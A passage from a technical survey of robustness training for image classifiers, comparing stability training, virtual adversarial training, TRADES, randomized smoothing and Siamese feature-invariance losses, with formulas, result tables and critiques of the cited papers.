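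Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the final fully connected layers with the stability loss, so stability training may not have produced a better feature extractor. In the published Inception designs, the only fully connected layer on the main path computes the class scores, which makes it the head c. If they kept that design, the feature extractor g did not change and the whole gain came from the head, which would be evidence against Wang and colleagues' claim that c hardly matters. In image search, the output is itself a feature vector, so fine-tuning did change the features there, but not the convolutional layers that feed into them.

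Zheng and colleagues add that training the whole network with the stability loss from the start performed equally well. That saves computing time, but also suggests that the stability loss did little to improve the earlier layers.

### Cross-entropy under the name of KL

For classification, Zheng and colleagues say that they use the KL divergence as D. The formula they print is

$$-\sum_j p_j(x)\,\log p_j(x'),$$

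which is the cross-entropy between the two predictions. It equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, $-\sum_j p_j(x)\log p_j(x)$, a measure of how undecided the network is about x. The table compares the two losses for three classes, the first of which is correct, and adds the label loss on x':

| Prediction on x | Prediction on x' | KL divergence | Cross-entropy | Label loss on x' |
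|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.085 | 0.887 | 0.693 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.802 | 0.357 |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0 | 0.112 | 4.605 |

Only the label loss penalizes the network in the last row for confidently misclassifying both images. That network's KL divergence is zero, and its cross-entropy is far lower than that of the network in the first row, which classifies both images correctly.

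In the middle row, the two predictions are identical, so the KL divergence is zero. The cross-entropy is still 0.802, and the network can lower it by becoming more certain. If the gradient flows through the clean prediction, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the leading class's score is −0.31, so a training step raises that score whether or not the class is correct. Cross-entropy therefore rewards confidence as well as consistency. With a stop-gradient on the clean prediction, the two losses have the same gradient, because they differ only by the entropy of that prediction, which is then a constant. Zheng and colleagues don't mention a stop-gradient, and in their diagram the stability loss uses both outputs.

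### Rotation, thumbnails and other distortions

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared stability training with data augmentation on a wider range of distortions. They trained a ResNet-18 on undistorted images from 200 ImageNet classes for 30 epochs, then for ten more with either method. Both methods used the same kinds of perturbed copies: Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, thumbnails, rotations or crops. Data augmentation replaced an image with its distorted version either every time or half the time.

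When training and testing both used Gaussian noise, augmentation beat stability training only near the noise level it had trained for (σ = 0.05), and only if every training image was noisy. At other levels stability training did better. Badly chosen settings made some augmented networks much worse than the starting network. Showing the clean image half the time reduced this damage but also lowered peak performance, which supports the suspicion that the amount of noisy data explains part of the drop in Zheng and colleagues' ranking score. Doubling the number of augmentation epochs, so that both methods processed the same number of images, changed little.

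The two methods differed more on distortions not seen in training. After training on thumbnails, even the best augmented network was nearly 10% less accurate on JPEG images than the starting network, while stability training did not reduce accuracy. Stability training worked best with Gaussian noise for every noise-like distortion tested, whereas augmentation always worked best when the training and test distortions matched. Neither method made networks trained on noise-like distortions robust to geometric ones.

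For rotations, Laermann and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with its average over both directions:

$$D_{\text{sym}} = \tfrac12\big(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big).$$

For the first pair in the table above, the two directions give 0.085 and 0.092, so the average is 0.089. They reason that a noisy image has an obvious clean reference, while a photograph and its rotated copy are equally good pictures. The symmetric loss beat the original one at every non-zero rotation, and up to 30 degrees it was better than augmentation too. With its worst settings, it lowered accuracy on upright images below that of the starting network, which the original loss did not do. (Their printed formula for the one-directional KL divergence has a stray minus sign. Minimising it as printed would push the two predictions apart.)

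Laermann and colleagues plot the best network from each grid of settings, judged by its accuracy on the distorted test images. For Gaussian noise, the grid contained twelve stability-trained networks and eight augmented ones, so stability training had more chances to produce a high score by luck. Small differences between the best networks therefore mean little, but the extra chances can't explain the large failures of augmentation on unfamiliar distortions.

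### Virtual adversarial training

Robustness to JPEG compression and noise does not extend to adversarial attacks. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with Zheng and colleagues' loss. The network classified 94.64% of clean images correctly but only 0.15% under twenty-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

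Virtual adversarial training keeps the comparison of predictions and searches for the worst copy. Miyato and colleagues define the perturbation as

$$r_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big)$$

and add the resulting KL divergence to the label loss on x. The word "virtual" refers to the missing label: the network's own prediction on x takes its place.

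Because the KL divergence has a gradient of zero at r = 0, Miyato and colleagues use the next term in its expansion,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big) \approx \tfrac12\, r^{\top} H\, r ,$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to r. Among all r of length ε, this expression is largest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. For an MNIST digit, H has 784 × 784 entries, and finding its eigenvectors directly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Power iteration avoids building the matrix:

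1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the image a tiny distance ξ along d and compute the gradient of the KL divergence there by backpropagation. Since the gradient at r = 0 is zero, this is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary, then set $r_{\text{adv}} = \varepsilon d$.

Each round turns d further towards the leading eigenvector, and Miyato and colleagues found one round sufficient. The low rank of H probably helps. The KL divergence depends on the image only through the class probabilities, which add up to one, so for ten classes H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. Multiplying d by H once removes d's components in the other 775 or more directions. With one round, a training step needs at most three forward and backward passes, about as many as FGSM training on both x and x'.

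Miyato and colleagues treat $r_{\text{adv}}$ as a constant when they update the weights. They also put a stop-gradient on the prediction for x, so only the prediction for the perturbed copy moves towards the prediction for x. Both choices lowered the test error. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, write the resulting loss as a cross-entropy plus a constant, so the distinction between the two losses no longer matters here.

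Kim and colleagues also noticed that the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. The expansion gives r and −r the same value, although the true KL divergence can differ. Suppose a two-class network gives x a 90% probability of being a 3, and the perturbation can raise or lower the score of "3" by 1. The expansion gives 0.045 for both directions. The actual divergence is 0.059 when the score falls and 0.035 when it rises, which only makes the network more confident in its answer. With a random starting direction, one round of power iteration picks the direction with the smaller divergence half the time in this example. Kim and colleagues therefore compute the divergence for both signs and keep the larger.

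On MNIST with all labels, averaged over ten runs, the clean test errors were:

| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.11% |
| KL loss, random direction | 0.843% |
| Label loss, adversarial, L-infinity | 0.788% |
| Label loss, adversarial, L2 | 0.708% |
| KL loss, adversarial (virtual adversarial training) | 0.637% |

Using an adversarial direction instead of a random one, with the same loss, removes about a quarter of the remaining errors. But these errors are on clean digits. Miyato and colleagues aimed to improve generalisation and did not attack the trained networks.

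### Learning from unlabelled images

Since the KL term needs no label, it can also use unlabelled images, and this is where virtual adversarial training made the most difference. Miyato and colleagues kept only a few labels and computed the KL term on labelled and unlabelled images alike:

| Dataset | Labels used | Error, labels only | Error, virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 21.98% | 2.33% |
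| MNIST | 1,000 | 7.25% | 1.36% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 1,000 | 43.21% | 24.63% |
| NORB (photographed toys) | 1,000 | 20.00% | 9.88% |

The network with 100 labels also benefited from a validation set of 1,000 labelled digits, which the researchers used to choose ε. A competing method, the ladder network, had a lower error rate with 100 labels, 1.06%.

Kim and colleagues explain why consistency on unlabelled images helps. If a decision boundary runs through a dense cloud of images, many of them have neighbours on the other side, and each such pair adds to the loss. Training therefore pushes the boundary into sparse regions. That is useful if the true classes form separate clouds, which researchers call the cluster assumption, because a few labels are then enough to name each cloud. Kim and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and for small perturbations, a classifier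 that is stable everywhere and fits the labelled images approaches the best possible one exponentially fast as labels are added. (As printed, their stability measure counts an image only if every perturbation changes its label, including a perturbation of zero, so the measure is always zero. They presumably mean that at least one perturbation changes it.)

The perturbation budget limits how far this effect reaches. Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, illustrate the problem with two interlocking crescents of points. With a small ε, the gaps between neighbouring points are too wide for the loss to connect them, and the boundary cuts through a crescent. With a large ε, the perturbed points land in the other crescent. Suzuki and Sato therefore search over transformations that should preserve the class, such as small shifts, stretches and colour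 changes, instead of adding noise. An affine transformation has only six parameters. If the transformed image varies smoothly with the parameters, and some setting leaves the image unchanged, the same power iteration finds the worst transformation. This method made fewer errors on CIFAR-10 and SVHN than virtual adversarial training. Including geometric changes in the search also addresses the gap that Laermann and colleagues found between noise and rotation.

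### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues turned the comparison of predictions into a defence against attacks. They call their method TRADES and derive it from an exact split of the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal R_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

The natural error $\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error $\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack within the budget to change the prediction. The best-known TRADES network for CIFAR-10 has 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD. Its robust error of 43.39% is the sum of a 15.08% natural error and a 28.31% boundary error.

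Neither error has a useful gradient, because both count mistakes. For a two-class network whose score f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other, Zhang and colleagues replace each count with a smooth upper bound. The usual label loss takes care of the natural error. For the boundary error, they note that a prediction flips exactly when f(x) and f(x') have opposite signs, that is, when their product is negative. A loss φ that is at least 1 for negative arguments then bounds the count:

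$$\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}} \le \mathbb E \max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

The bound drops the requirement that the clean prediction be correct. TRADES therefore also penalises unstable predictions on images the network misclassifies, although an attacker gains nothing by changing those predictions. The label loss and the stability loss conflict on these images.

For several classes, the method becomes

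$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \frac1\lambda \max_{x'} L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big],$$

which is the stability training objective with 1/λ in the role of α and an adversarial x'. Zhang and colleagues describe this step as a heuristic. To find x', they start from x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and run ten PGD steps that raise the disagreement. Unlike virtual adversarial training, TRADES lets the gradient flow through both predictions.

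The paper also proves that the bound is tight, but only in the sense that some distribution and some classifier come arbitrarily close to it. To test the bound on real data, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to tell 1s from 3s in MNIST and found differences of about 0.006 to 0.007 between the two sides of the inequality. They call these differences very small, but the robust error was also only 0.006 to 0.007, so the bound was about twice the quantity it bounds.

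The weight 1/λ moves the network along the trade-off. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and twenty-step PGD, the results were:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

On the larger network, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues gave 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% accuracy under the same attack. TRADES with 1/λ = 1 did slightly better on both, at 88.64% and 49.14%. With 1/λ = 6, its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower than that of adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher, at 56.61%. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered this only to 56.43%. The robust accuracies predate AutoAttack and are probably somewhat too high. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which the attackers saw only the predicted labels.

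To show that accuracy and robustness can conflict, Zhang and colleagues divide a line into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier has a robust error of 100%, because every point has a neighbour of the other class within the budget, while one that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%. In this example the true label changes within the budget, which is uncommon in photographs at 8/255, so it doesn't explain why robust CIFAR-10 networks lose clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes part of the loss to limited training data. It proves that in linear regression without noise, the trade-off disappears when robust training can also use unlabelled data. The comparison term in TRADES can use such data directly, since it contains no label.

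*THAT* (2021) describes a weakness of the comparison term when there are many classes: those with probabilities close to zero can dominate the KL divergence. Suppose one class has a probability of 50% and 1,000 others have 0.05% each. If an attack raises half of the small probabilities to 0.075% and lowers the rest to 0.025%, the leading class stays at 50% but the KL divergence is 0.072. If the attack instead lowers the leading class to 40% and spreads the difference evenly over the others, the divergence is only 0.020. When the small probabilities dominate, the loss mostly penalises changes that can't alter the predicted class. *THAT* avoids this by comparing feature vectors.

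Recent work uses the same structure. Chao Pan's fast method from 2026, described in the previous section, differs from TRADES mainly in that it searches for x' in one step, which takes less compute, and resets weights.

### Random pairs and certified robustness

Random copies are more useful against attacks when they are used in randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) combined this defence with stability training.

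The guarantee rests on how much two clouds of noisy images overlap. Add Gaussian noise of strength σ to an image and to an attacked version of it at an L2 distance of ℓ. A measure called the Rényi divergence of order a, a relative of the KL divergence, puts the two clouds $a\ell^2/2\sigma^2$ apart. Running the network on both clouds can't increase this divergence. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of the most common and second most common answers for the original image. Li and colleagues calculate the smallest divergence, $b_a(p_1,p_2)$, at which another answer could take the lead. No attack can therefore change the result if

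$$\ell^2 < \sup_{a>1}\frac{2\sigma^2}{a}\,b_a(p_1,p_2).$$

On CIFAR-10 they used σ = 100/255. If 90% of the noisy copies get one label and 10% another, the formula certifies the image up to a distance of about 0.40. If the split is 99% to 1%, the distance rises to about 0.75. Stability training therefore increases the certified distance by making the network's answers on noisy copies steadier. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter soon proved a better formula, $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It certifies about 0.50 for the 90–10 split.

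Li and colleagues certified 65.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 36/255, or 0.14, with 80.5% accuracy on clean images. The strongest earlier method in their comparison, a cascade of networks trained for provable robustness, had 58.7% certified accuracy and 68.8% clean accuracy. On MNIST, at a distance of 1.58, the cascade had higher certified accuracy (74.6% against 69.0%) but much lower clean accuracy (81.4% against 98.9%). The certificates hold with 95% confidence because the vote shares come from a limited number of samples, and the researchers reduced the accuracies to account for this.

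Without noise at test time, the stability-trained network was vulnerable, and Li and colleagues say they do not claim that stability training alone gives adversarial robustness. They do claim that it works better than the noise augmentation Cohen and colleagues used. Their plots show a clear gain over a network "without stability training", but don't show whether that network was trained on noisy images. The usual objection to noise augmentation is also weaker here, because a smoothed classifier never has to classify a clean image.

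### Random pairs without noise at test time

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, obtained some robustness from random pairs alone. They add or subtract ε at random for each input value to get a perturbation ρ, and compare the outputs at two opposite corners of the box, x + ρ and x − ρ. The clean image appears only in the label loss. For small changes the difference between the two outputs is about 2Jρ, where J is the Jacobian, and its expected squared length is

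$$4\varepsilon^2\sum_i s_i^2 .$$

As with Gaussian noise, the penalty covers all the singular values, so a large enough weight on the loss also keeps the largest one small. With ten class scores, J has at most ten nonzero singular values, and training reduces the smaller ones too, even where they are harmless.

Opposite corners have a blind spot. If the score of the correct class is 5 at x and 1 at both corners, the comparison gives zero. Jin and Rinard use a second loss that can close this gap by comparing the inner workings of the network. A unit in their network outputs zero when its input is negative. If every unit's input has the same sign at both corners, the whole line between the corners lies on one linear piece of the network, and the output at x must be exactly halfway between the other two. Counting the units that switch would give no useful gradient, so for inputs u and v to the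 same unit they use

$$\big|\tanh(8u)-\tanh(8v)\big| .$$

The loss is almost zero for inputs of 1 and 2 but 1.33 for inputs of −0.1 and 0.1, so it penalises small changes that switch a unit far more than large changes that don't. At each training step, it still covers only one line through the box for each image.

With a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two losses needed each other:

| Losses on the random pair | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
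|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 34.74% | 20.11% |
| Unit switches only | 90.24% | 24.87% |
| Both | 69.95% | 40.54% |

Under AutoAttack, the network trained with both losses kept 36.90% accuracy, so gradient masking explains little of its robustness. It also reached 57.53% at the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Each training step needs only about three parallel forward passes and no attack, and training took three hours on one GPU. But the network's clean accuracy is about 25 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-18.

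Jin and Rinard also trained a much smaller network, for which a solver could check every allowed perturbation exactly. The solver proved that 21.04% of the test images keep their correct label at 8/255, while 25.56% had kept it under the PGD attack. The 21.04% is the best result only among networks checked by an exact solver, where the previous figure was 20.27%, though Jin and Rinard call it the best verified result. Four methods that build a provable bound into training reached between 21.78% and 35.2% in the same comparison.

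## Siamese training: comparing the two feature vectors

Siamese training compares the feature vectors g(x) and g(x') before the classification head turns them into scores, whereas stability training and virtual adversarial training compare the head's outputs. The name comes from a much older network design, whose loss usually includes a term for pairs of inputs that the network has to keep apart. The 2016 robustness version leaves this term out.

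### Signature verification and the contrastive loss

*Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network* (Bromley, Guyon and colleagues, 1993) describes a network for detecting forged signatures written on a pen-input tablet. It consists of two identical sub-networks joined at their outputs. Each sub-network extracts features from one signature, and a joining unit measures the distance between the two feature vectors. Only one sub-network is needed after training. The journal version, *Signature Verification using a Siamese Time Delay Neural Network* (Bromley, Bentz and colleagues, 1993), describes how this sub-network turns a new signature into a feature vector. The system accepts the signature if the distance between this vector and one stored for that signer is below a threshold.

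The two halves of a Siamese network share their weights, so they are one function g applied twice. Pal and Singh (2026), in *Integrated Feature Selection for classification and Representation Learning with Group-Lasso Siamese Networks*, point out that such a network can compare new inputs without retraining. For example, a bank could add a new customer by storing one more feature vector.

The usual way to train a Siamese network is the contrastive loss, which goes back to Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*. Lecture slides by LeCun (2007) give the rule: make the distance small for similar inputs, such as two with the same label, and large for different ones. Let D be the distance between the two feature vectors, and let s be 0 for a similar pair and 1 for a dissimilar one. In the form that Pal and Singh use, the loss is

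$$\tfrac12\Big[(1-s)\,D^2 + s\,\max\big(0,\;m-D^2\big)\Big].$$

The loss always penalizes the distance between the feature vectors of a similar pair. It penalizes a dissimilar pair only while the squared distance D² is below the margin m, so pushing the pair further apart once D² reaches m does not reduce the loss.

Lee and colleagues quote another version from earlier work, in which the loss for a dissimilar pair is $\max(0,\,m-D)^2$. The gradients of the two versions are very different. With m = 1 and a factor of ½ in front of both, the gradient with respect to D for a dissimilar pair at a distance of 0.1 has size 0.1 in Pal and Singh's version and 0.9 in the other. At a distance of 0.9, these sizes are swapped. Pal and Singh's version therefore does little to separate dissimilar inputs that the network has placed very close together, even though these most need separating.

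The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of training examples, as LeCun notes. MNIST's 60,000 training digits make about 1.8 billion pairs, so in practice training uses only a sample of them.

### Siamese training with similar pairs only

Wang and colleagues kept the two weight-sharing copies and dropped the dissimilar pairs. For inputs x and x' that the oracle considers close, their objective is

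$$\min_w\;\big\|g(x;w)-g(x';w)\big\|_2 ,$$

where w stands for the network's weights. The copy x' is a randomly perturbed version of x, and the features come from the last layer before the head. They chose the Euclidean distance but say that many others would do.

The argument for this loss is geometric. If g is roughly linear near x, the images whose feature vectors lie within a distance r of g(x) fill an ellipsoid, which extends a distance of $r/s_i$ in the direction that g stretches by the singular value $s_i$. In an ordinary network the ellipsoid is very thin in some directions, so an attacker can change the features a lot by moving the image slightly along one of them. Siamese training is supposed to make the ellipsoid rounder.

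Random pairs can do this even though a random perturbation almost never points along the thin direction. In the earlier example, one direction had a singular value of 10 and the other 3,071 had 0.1. The expected squared feature distance under Gaussian noise is proportional to the sum of the squared singular values, which is about 131. The sensitive direction contributes 100 of that, so the loss mostly penalizes sensitivity in that direction. But the loss is small to begin with, so it needs a large weight to have much effect.

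Wang and colleagues also considered comparing the outputs of f instead of the features. They prefer features because a small feature distance implies a small output difference, while the reverse may not hold. This is correct, but the feature loss also penalises feature changes that barely affect the outputs, and those changes do no harm unless someone later attaches a different head.

Zheng and colleagues' stability loss for image search already had nearly this form, but they used it with embeddings of length 1 and a triplet loss, and both details matter.

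### Collapse and rescaling

An extractor can minimise the Siamese objective by mapping every image to the same vector, a failure called collapse, because the feature distance is then zero for every pair. Wang and colleagues do not say whether or how they combined a label term with the feature distance. Something must have kept the classes apart, because their Siamese-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 93.96% of clean images correctly. They describe the method as using copies of a network that one wants to improve, which suggests that they fine-tuned a trained classifier. They may have stopped before the features collapsed, or kept the label loss without mentioning it. These are quite different methods, and anyone reproducing the results has to guess which one they used.

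A label loss rules out collapse, but the network can still reduce the feature distance by rescaling, as described earlier. Dividing every feature by 10 and multiplying the head's weights by 10 cuts the distance tenfold without changing any prediction. Weight decay limits this rescaling by penalising large weights in the head, but some shrinking still lowers the total loss.

The usual remedies deal with different halves of the problem:

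| Addition to the feature distance | Does collapse still pay? | Does shrinking the features still pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss | No, with ten balanced classes the cross-entropy would be at least 2.3 | Yes |
| Features of length 1, or cosine distance | Yes | No, the scale has no effect |
| Dissimilar pairs with a margin | No, every dissimilar pair would pay the full margin | Only until dissimilar pairs come within the margin |
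| Stop-gradient on g(x) | Yes, but training may not end up there | Yes |

A label loss together with normalised features closes both loopholes, and so does Zheng and colleagues' combination of unit-length embeddings and triplets.

Stop-gradient is the odd one out. It became popular through SimSiam, a 2021 method by Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He that trains image encoders on similar pairs alone. *Learning Robust and Task-Invariant Functional Representation from fMRI through Siamese Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), which applies SimSiam to brain scans, writes the loss for two altered versions of an input as

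$$-\tfrac12\cos(p_1,z_2)-\tfrac12\cos(p_2,z_1).$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two feature vectors, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the outputs of a small extra network, the predictor, applied to them. No gradient flows through the $z$ in either term. A constant output, the collapsed solution, still gives the lowest possible value, −1. The stop-gradient and the predictor only change how training proceeds, and in practice training with them tends to avoid this solution.

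Dissimilar pairs don't prevent every form of collapse either. Meta AI's *Understanding dimensional collapse* trained a network with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses both similar and dissimilar pairs, and collected its embeddings of the validation images. About 30 of the singular values had dropped to zero, which means the embeddings still differed from one another but left that many of the available dimensions unused.

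### Manifold regularised networks

Lee and colleagues had published the adversarial counterpart in 2015, a year before Siamese training had its name. Their method starts from the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values, and that neighbouring images are also neighbours on the surface. Earlier methods took each image's neighbours from the training set, but in thousands of dimensions even the nearest training images have little in common. Lee and colleagues therefore make a close neighbour for each image:

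$$x' = x+\beta\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_2}.$$

This is the L2 version of the one-step attack, with β as the length of the perturbation. The training loss is

$$L(x,y)+\lambda_m\,\tfrac12\,\big\|g(x)-g(x')\big\|_2^2$$

plus weight decay. The label appears only in the loss on x and in the search for x'. Gradients of the feature distance flow through both copies, so each feature vector moves towards the other.

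Lee and colleagues first trained the network without the feature loss, because the gradient of an untrained network gives no useful information about where its decisions are fragile. They set β to 2 for MNIST and to 200 for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The value of 200 applies to images whose contrast they had rescaled, so it is not comparable with the usual L2 budget of 0.5. As a rule of thumb, they recommend a β near the smallest distances between training images of the same class.

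They give clean accuracies, averaged over ten runs with the same architecture:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 88.259% | 96.897% |
| Dropout | 89.097% | 97.058% |
| Adversarial training and dropout | 89.837% | 97.323% |
| Manifold regularisation and dropout | 89.835% | 97.327% |

On clean images, training the network to label the adversarial copy correctly (adversarial training) and training it to match the copy's features to the original's (manifold regularisation) gave no measurable difference in accuracy. The two methods differ by 0.002 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.004 on SVHN, while the standard deviation between runs is about 0.2 and 0.05. Both improve on dropout by about 0.7 points on CIFAR-10. A larger network with a fourth convolutional layer reached 91.182% on CIFAR-10, which Lee and colleagues call a new record, although their table lists two methods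 with higher accuracy, 91.78% and 91.19%.

They also say that their networks are more resilient to adversarial examples, but they never measured accuracy under attack. They measured the distance between g(x) and g(x') instead, which fell to 3.57 in a feature space of 1,024 dimensions, or about 0.1 per feature. Individual features ranged from 0 to 2.74. Whether 3.57 is small depends on the feature margin, which they don't give.

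The features may also have become better organised by class, but the evidence is weak. The Dunn index, which divides the smallest distance between classes by the largest distance within a class, rose 46%, from 0.0297 to 0.0433. (Lee and colleagues write 31.45%, apparently because they divided by the new value.) The index depends on a few extreme images, and another standard measure, the silhouette coefficient, showed no significant difference.

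### When the feature loss works against the label loss

Nothing in these experiments shows whether pulling the features together helps against a strong attack. Futa Waseda, Ching-Chun Chang and Isao Echizen tested this in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. Their starting point is the most direct combination,

$$\alpha\,L(x',y)+\beta\,L(x,y)+\gamma\,\mathrm{Dist}\big(g(x),g(x')\big),$$

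with ten-step PGD on the label loss to make x' and the cosine distance as Dist. This objective has a label loss and ignores the scale of the features, so neither of the loopholes above is open.

Training with the label losses and the feature distance together still worked poorly. Waseda and colleagues compared the gradient of the label losses with that of the feature distance during training. The cosine between the two gradients stayed near zero, and they had opposite signs for more than 40% of the weights, so changing one of those weights to lower one loss raised the other.

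To find the cause, Waseda and colleagues split the feature distance into two terms, one that moves the features of x' towards those of x and one that moves the features of x towards those of x'. In the earlier example with the score 3a − 4b, the clean image has features (3, 1) and leads by 5, while an attacked copy at (2.34, 1.88) trails by 0.5. If the two vectors met halfway, both would lead by 2.25. This helps the attacked copy, but the clean image loses more than half of its lead, and the label loss on x then pushes its features back. The conflict became severe when they trained with only the term that moves the clean features, and it largely went away with only the term that moves the adversarial features. A stop-gradient on g(x) keeps only the term that moves the adversarial features, because it makes the clean features a fixed target.

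That cured the conflict but not the results. The other change they tried was to give clean and adversarial images separate batch normalisation layers during training. They used ResNet-18:

| Stop-gradient | Separate normalisation | Gradient cosine, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.06 | 82.93% | 46.50% | 60.23% | 19.66% |
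| Yes | No | 0.68 | 82.47% | 45.21% | 61.55% | 20.15% |
| No | Yes | 0.14 | 84.35% | 47.96% | 62.41% | 22.45% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.59 | 85.51% | 49.30% | 67.04% | 22.25% |

On CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient alone raised the gradient cosine from 0.06 to 0.68 but made both accuracies slightly worse. Separate normalisation alone improved both, although the gradients still conflicted. Gradient conflict is therefore a poor predictor of a network's accuracy. Waseda and colleagues explain that the stop-gradient removes half of the pull between clean and adversarial features, so they drift further apart and the shared normalisation layers fit both badly. This is plausible, and they did observe the drift. With separate normalisation, adding the stop-gradient improves clean accuracy by about 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. It improves robust accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and not at all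 on CIFAR-100. On a wider network, separate normalisation also accounted for most of the gain in robustness, raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.17% to 47.31%, while adding the stop-gradient raised it only to 47.98%.

At test time, every image goes through the adversarial layers. Using the clean layers instead raises the trained network's accuracy on unaltered images from 87.93% to 92.84%, but its accuracy under twenty-step PGD is then only 1.98%.

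Waseda and colleagues also borrowed SimSiam's two-layer predictor h, so the loss compares h(g(x')) with the fixed g(x). Because each new attack changes g(x'), the target relation keeps shifting during training, and they argue that the predictor absorbs these fluctuations so that the classifier doesn't have to. Adding the predictor raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.51% to 87.23% and left AutoAttack accuracy unchanged at 49.30%. The gain may also come from a weaker demand on the features, since g(x') no longer needs to equal g(x), only to contain enough information to predict it.

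The complete method, called AR-AT, also compares features at several late layers and adjusts the weights of the two label losses automatically. Its results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 AutoAttack | Wide network clean | Wide network AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.77% | 42.42% | 86.06% | 46.26% |
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% | 84.33% | 51.75% |
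| AR-AT | 87.82% | 49.02% | 90.89% | 50.77% |
| AR-AT with averaged weights | 86.44% | 50.28% | 90.06% | 54.03% |

AR-AT mainly improves clean accuracy, where it beats TRADES by more than six points on both networks. Its robust accuracy is half a point higher than that of TRADES on the small network and a point lower on the wide one. The last row isn't a fair comparison with the others because it uses weight averaging, which also improved ordinary adversarial training in Pan's benchmark.

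Waseda and colleagues measured the cosine between clean and adversarial features in the last layer before the head. It was 0.9985 (about 3 degrees) for the direct combination without any of the improvements, 0.9693 (14 degrees) for TRADES, 0.9450 (19 degrees) for AR-AT and 0.9423 (just under 20 degrees) for ordinary adversarial training. So the network with by far the closest features was less robust than both TRADES and AR-AT, and AR-AT's features were hardly closer than those of a network trained without any feature loss. A plot of the direct combination's features showed classes that were harder to tell apart, as one would expect from a partial collapse, in which all the features, including those of different classes, crowd together. A label loss rules out complete collapse, but evidently not this milder form.

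Waseda and colleagues found the same conflict in TRADES, which lets gradients flow through both predictions. Adding a stop-gradient and separate normalisation improved TRADES considerably. Some other defences avoid the problem by taking the clean features from a separate network with ordinary training. Waseda and colleagues suggest that these defences work for the same two reasons: the target stays fixed, and each network has its own normalisation layers. AR-AT depends on batch normalisation, so it does not transfer directly to transformers, which normalise each input separately.

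### Keeping the classes apart

If close features can come at the expense of separate classes, it makes sense to bring back the dissimilar pairs. In metric learning, where the output is an embedding and the distances are the whole point, they never left. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) starts from an image x, an image x⁺ of the same class and an image x⁻ of another class, with the loss

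$$\|g(x)-g(x^+)\|+\max\big(0,\;m-\|g(x)-g(x^-)\|\big).$$

An attacker has no fixed label to target, because the natural target for x is the centre of its class, which keeps moving until training ends. The defence therefore minimises the loss on adversarial versions of all three images. If an attack can move each feature vector by up to r, perturbing x alone can raise the loss by at most 2r (r for each distance), while perturbing all three images can raise it by as much as 4r.

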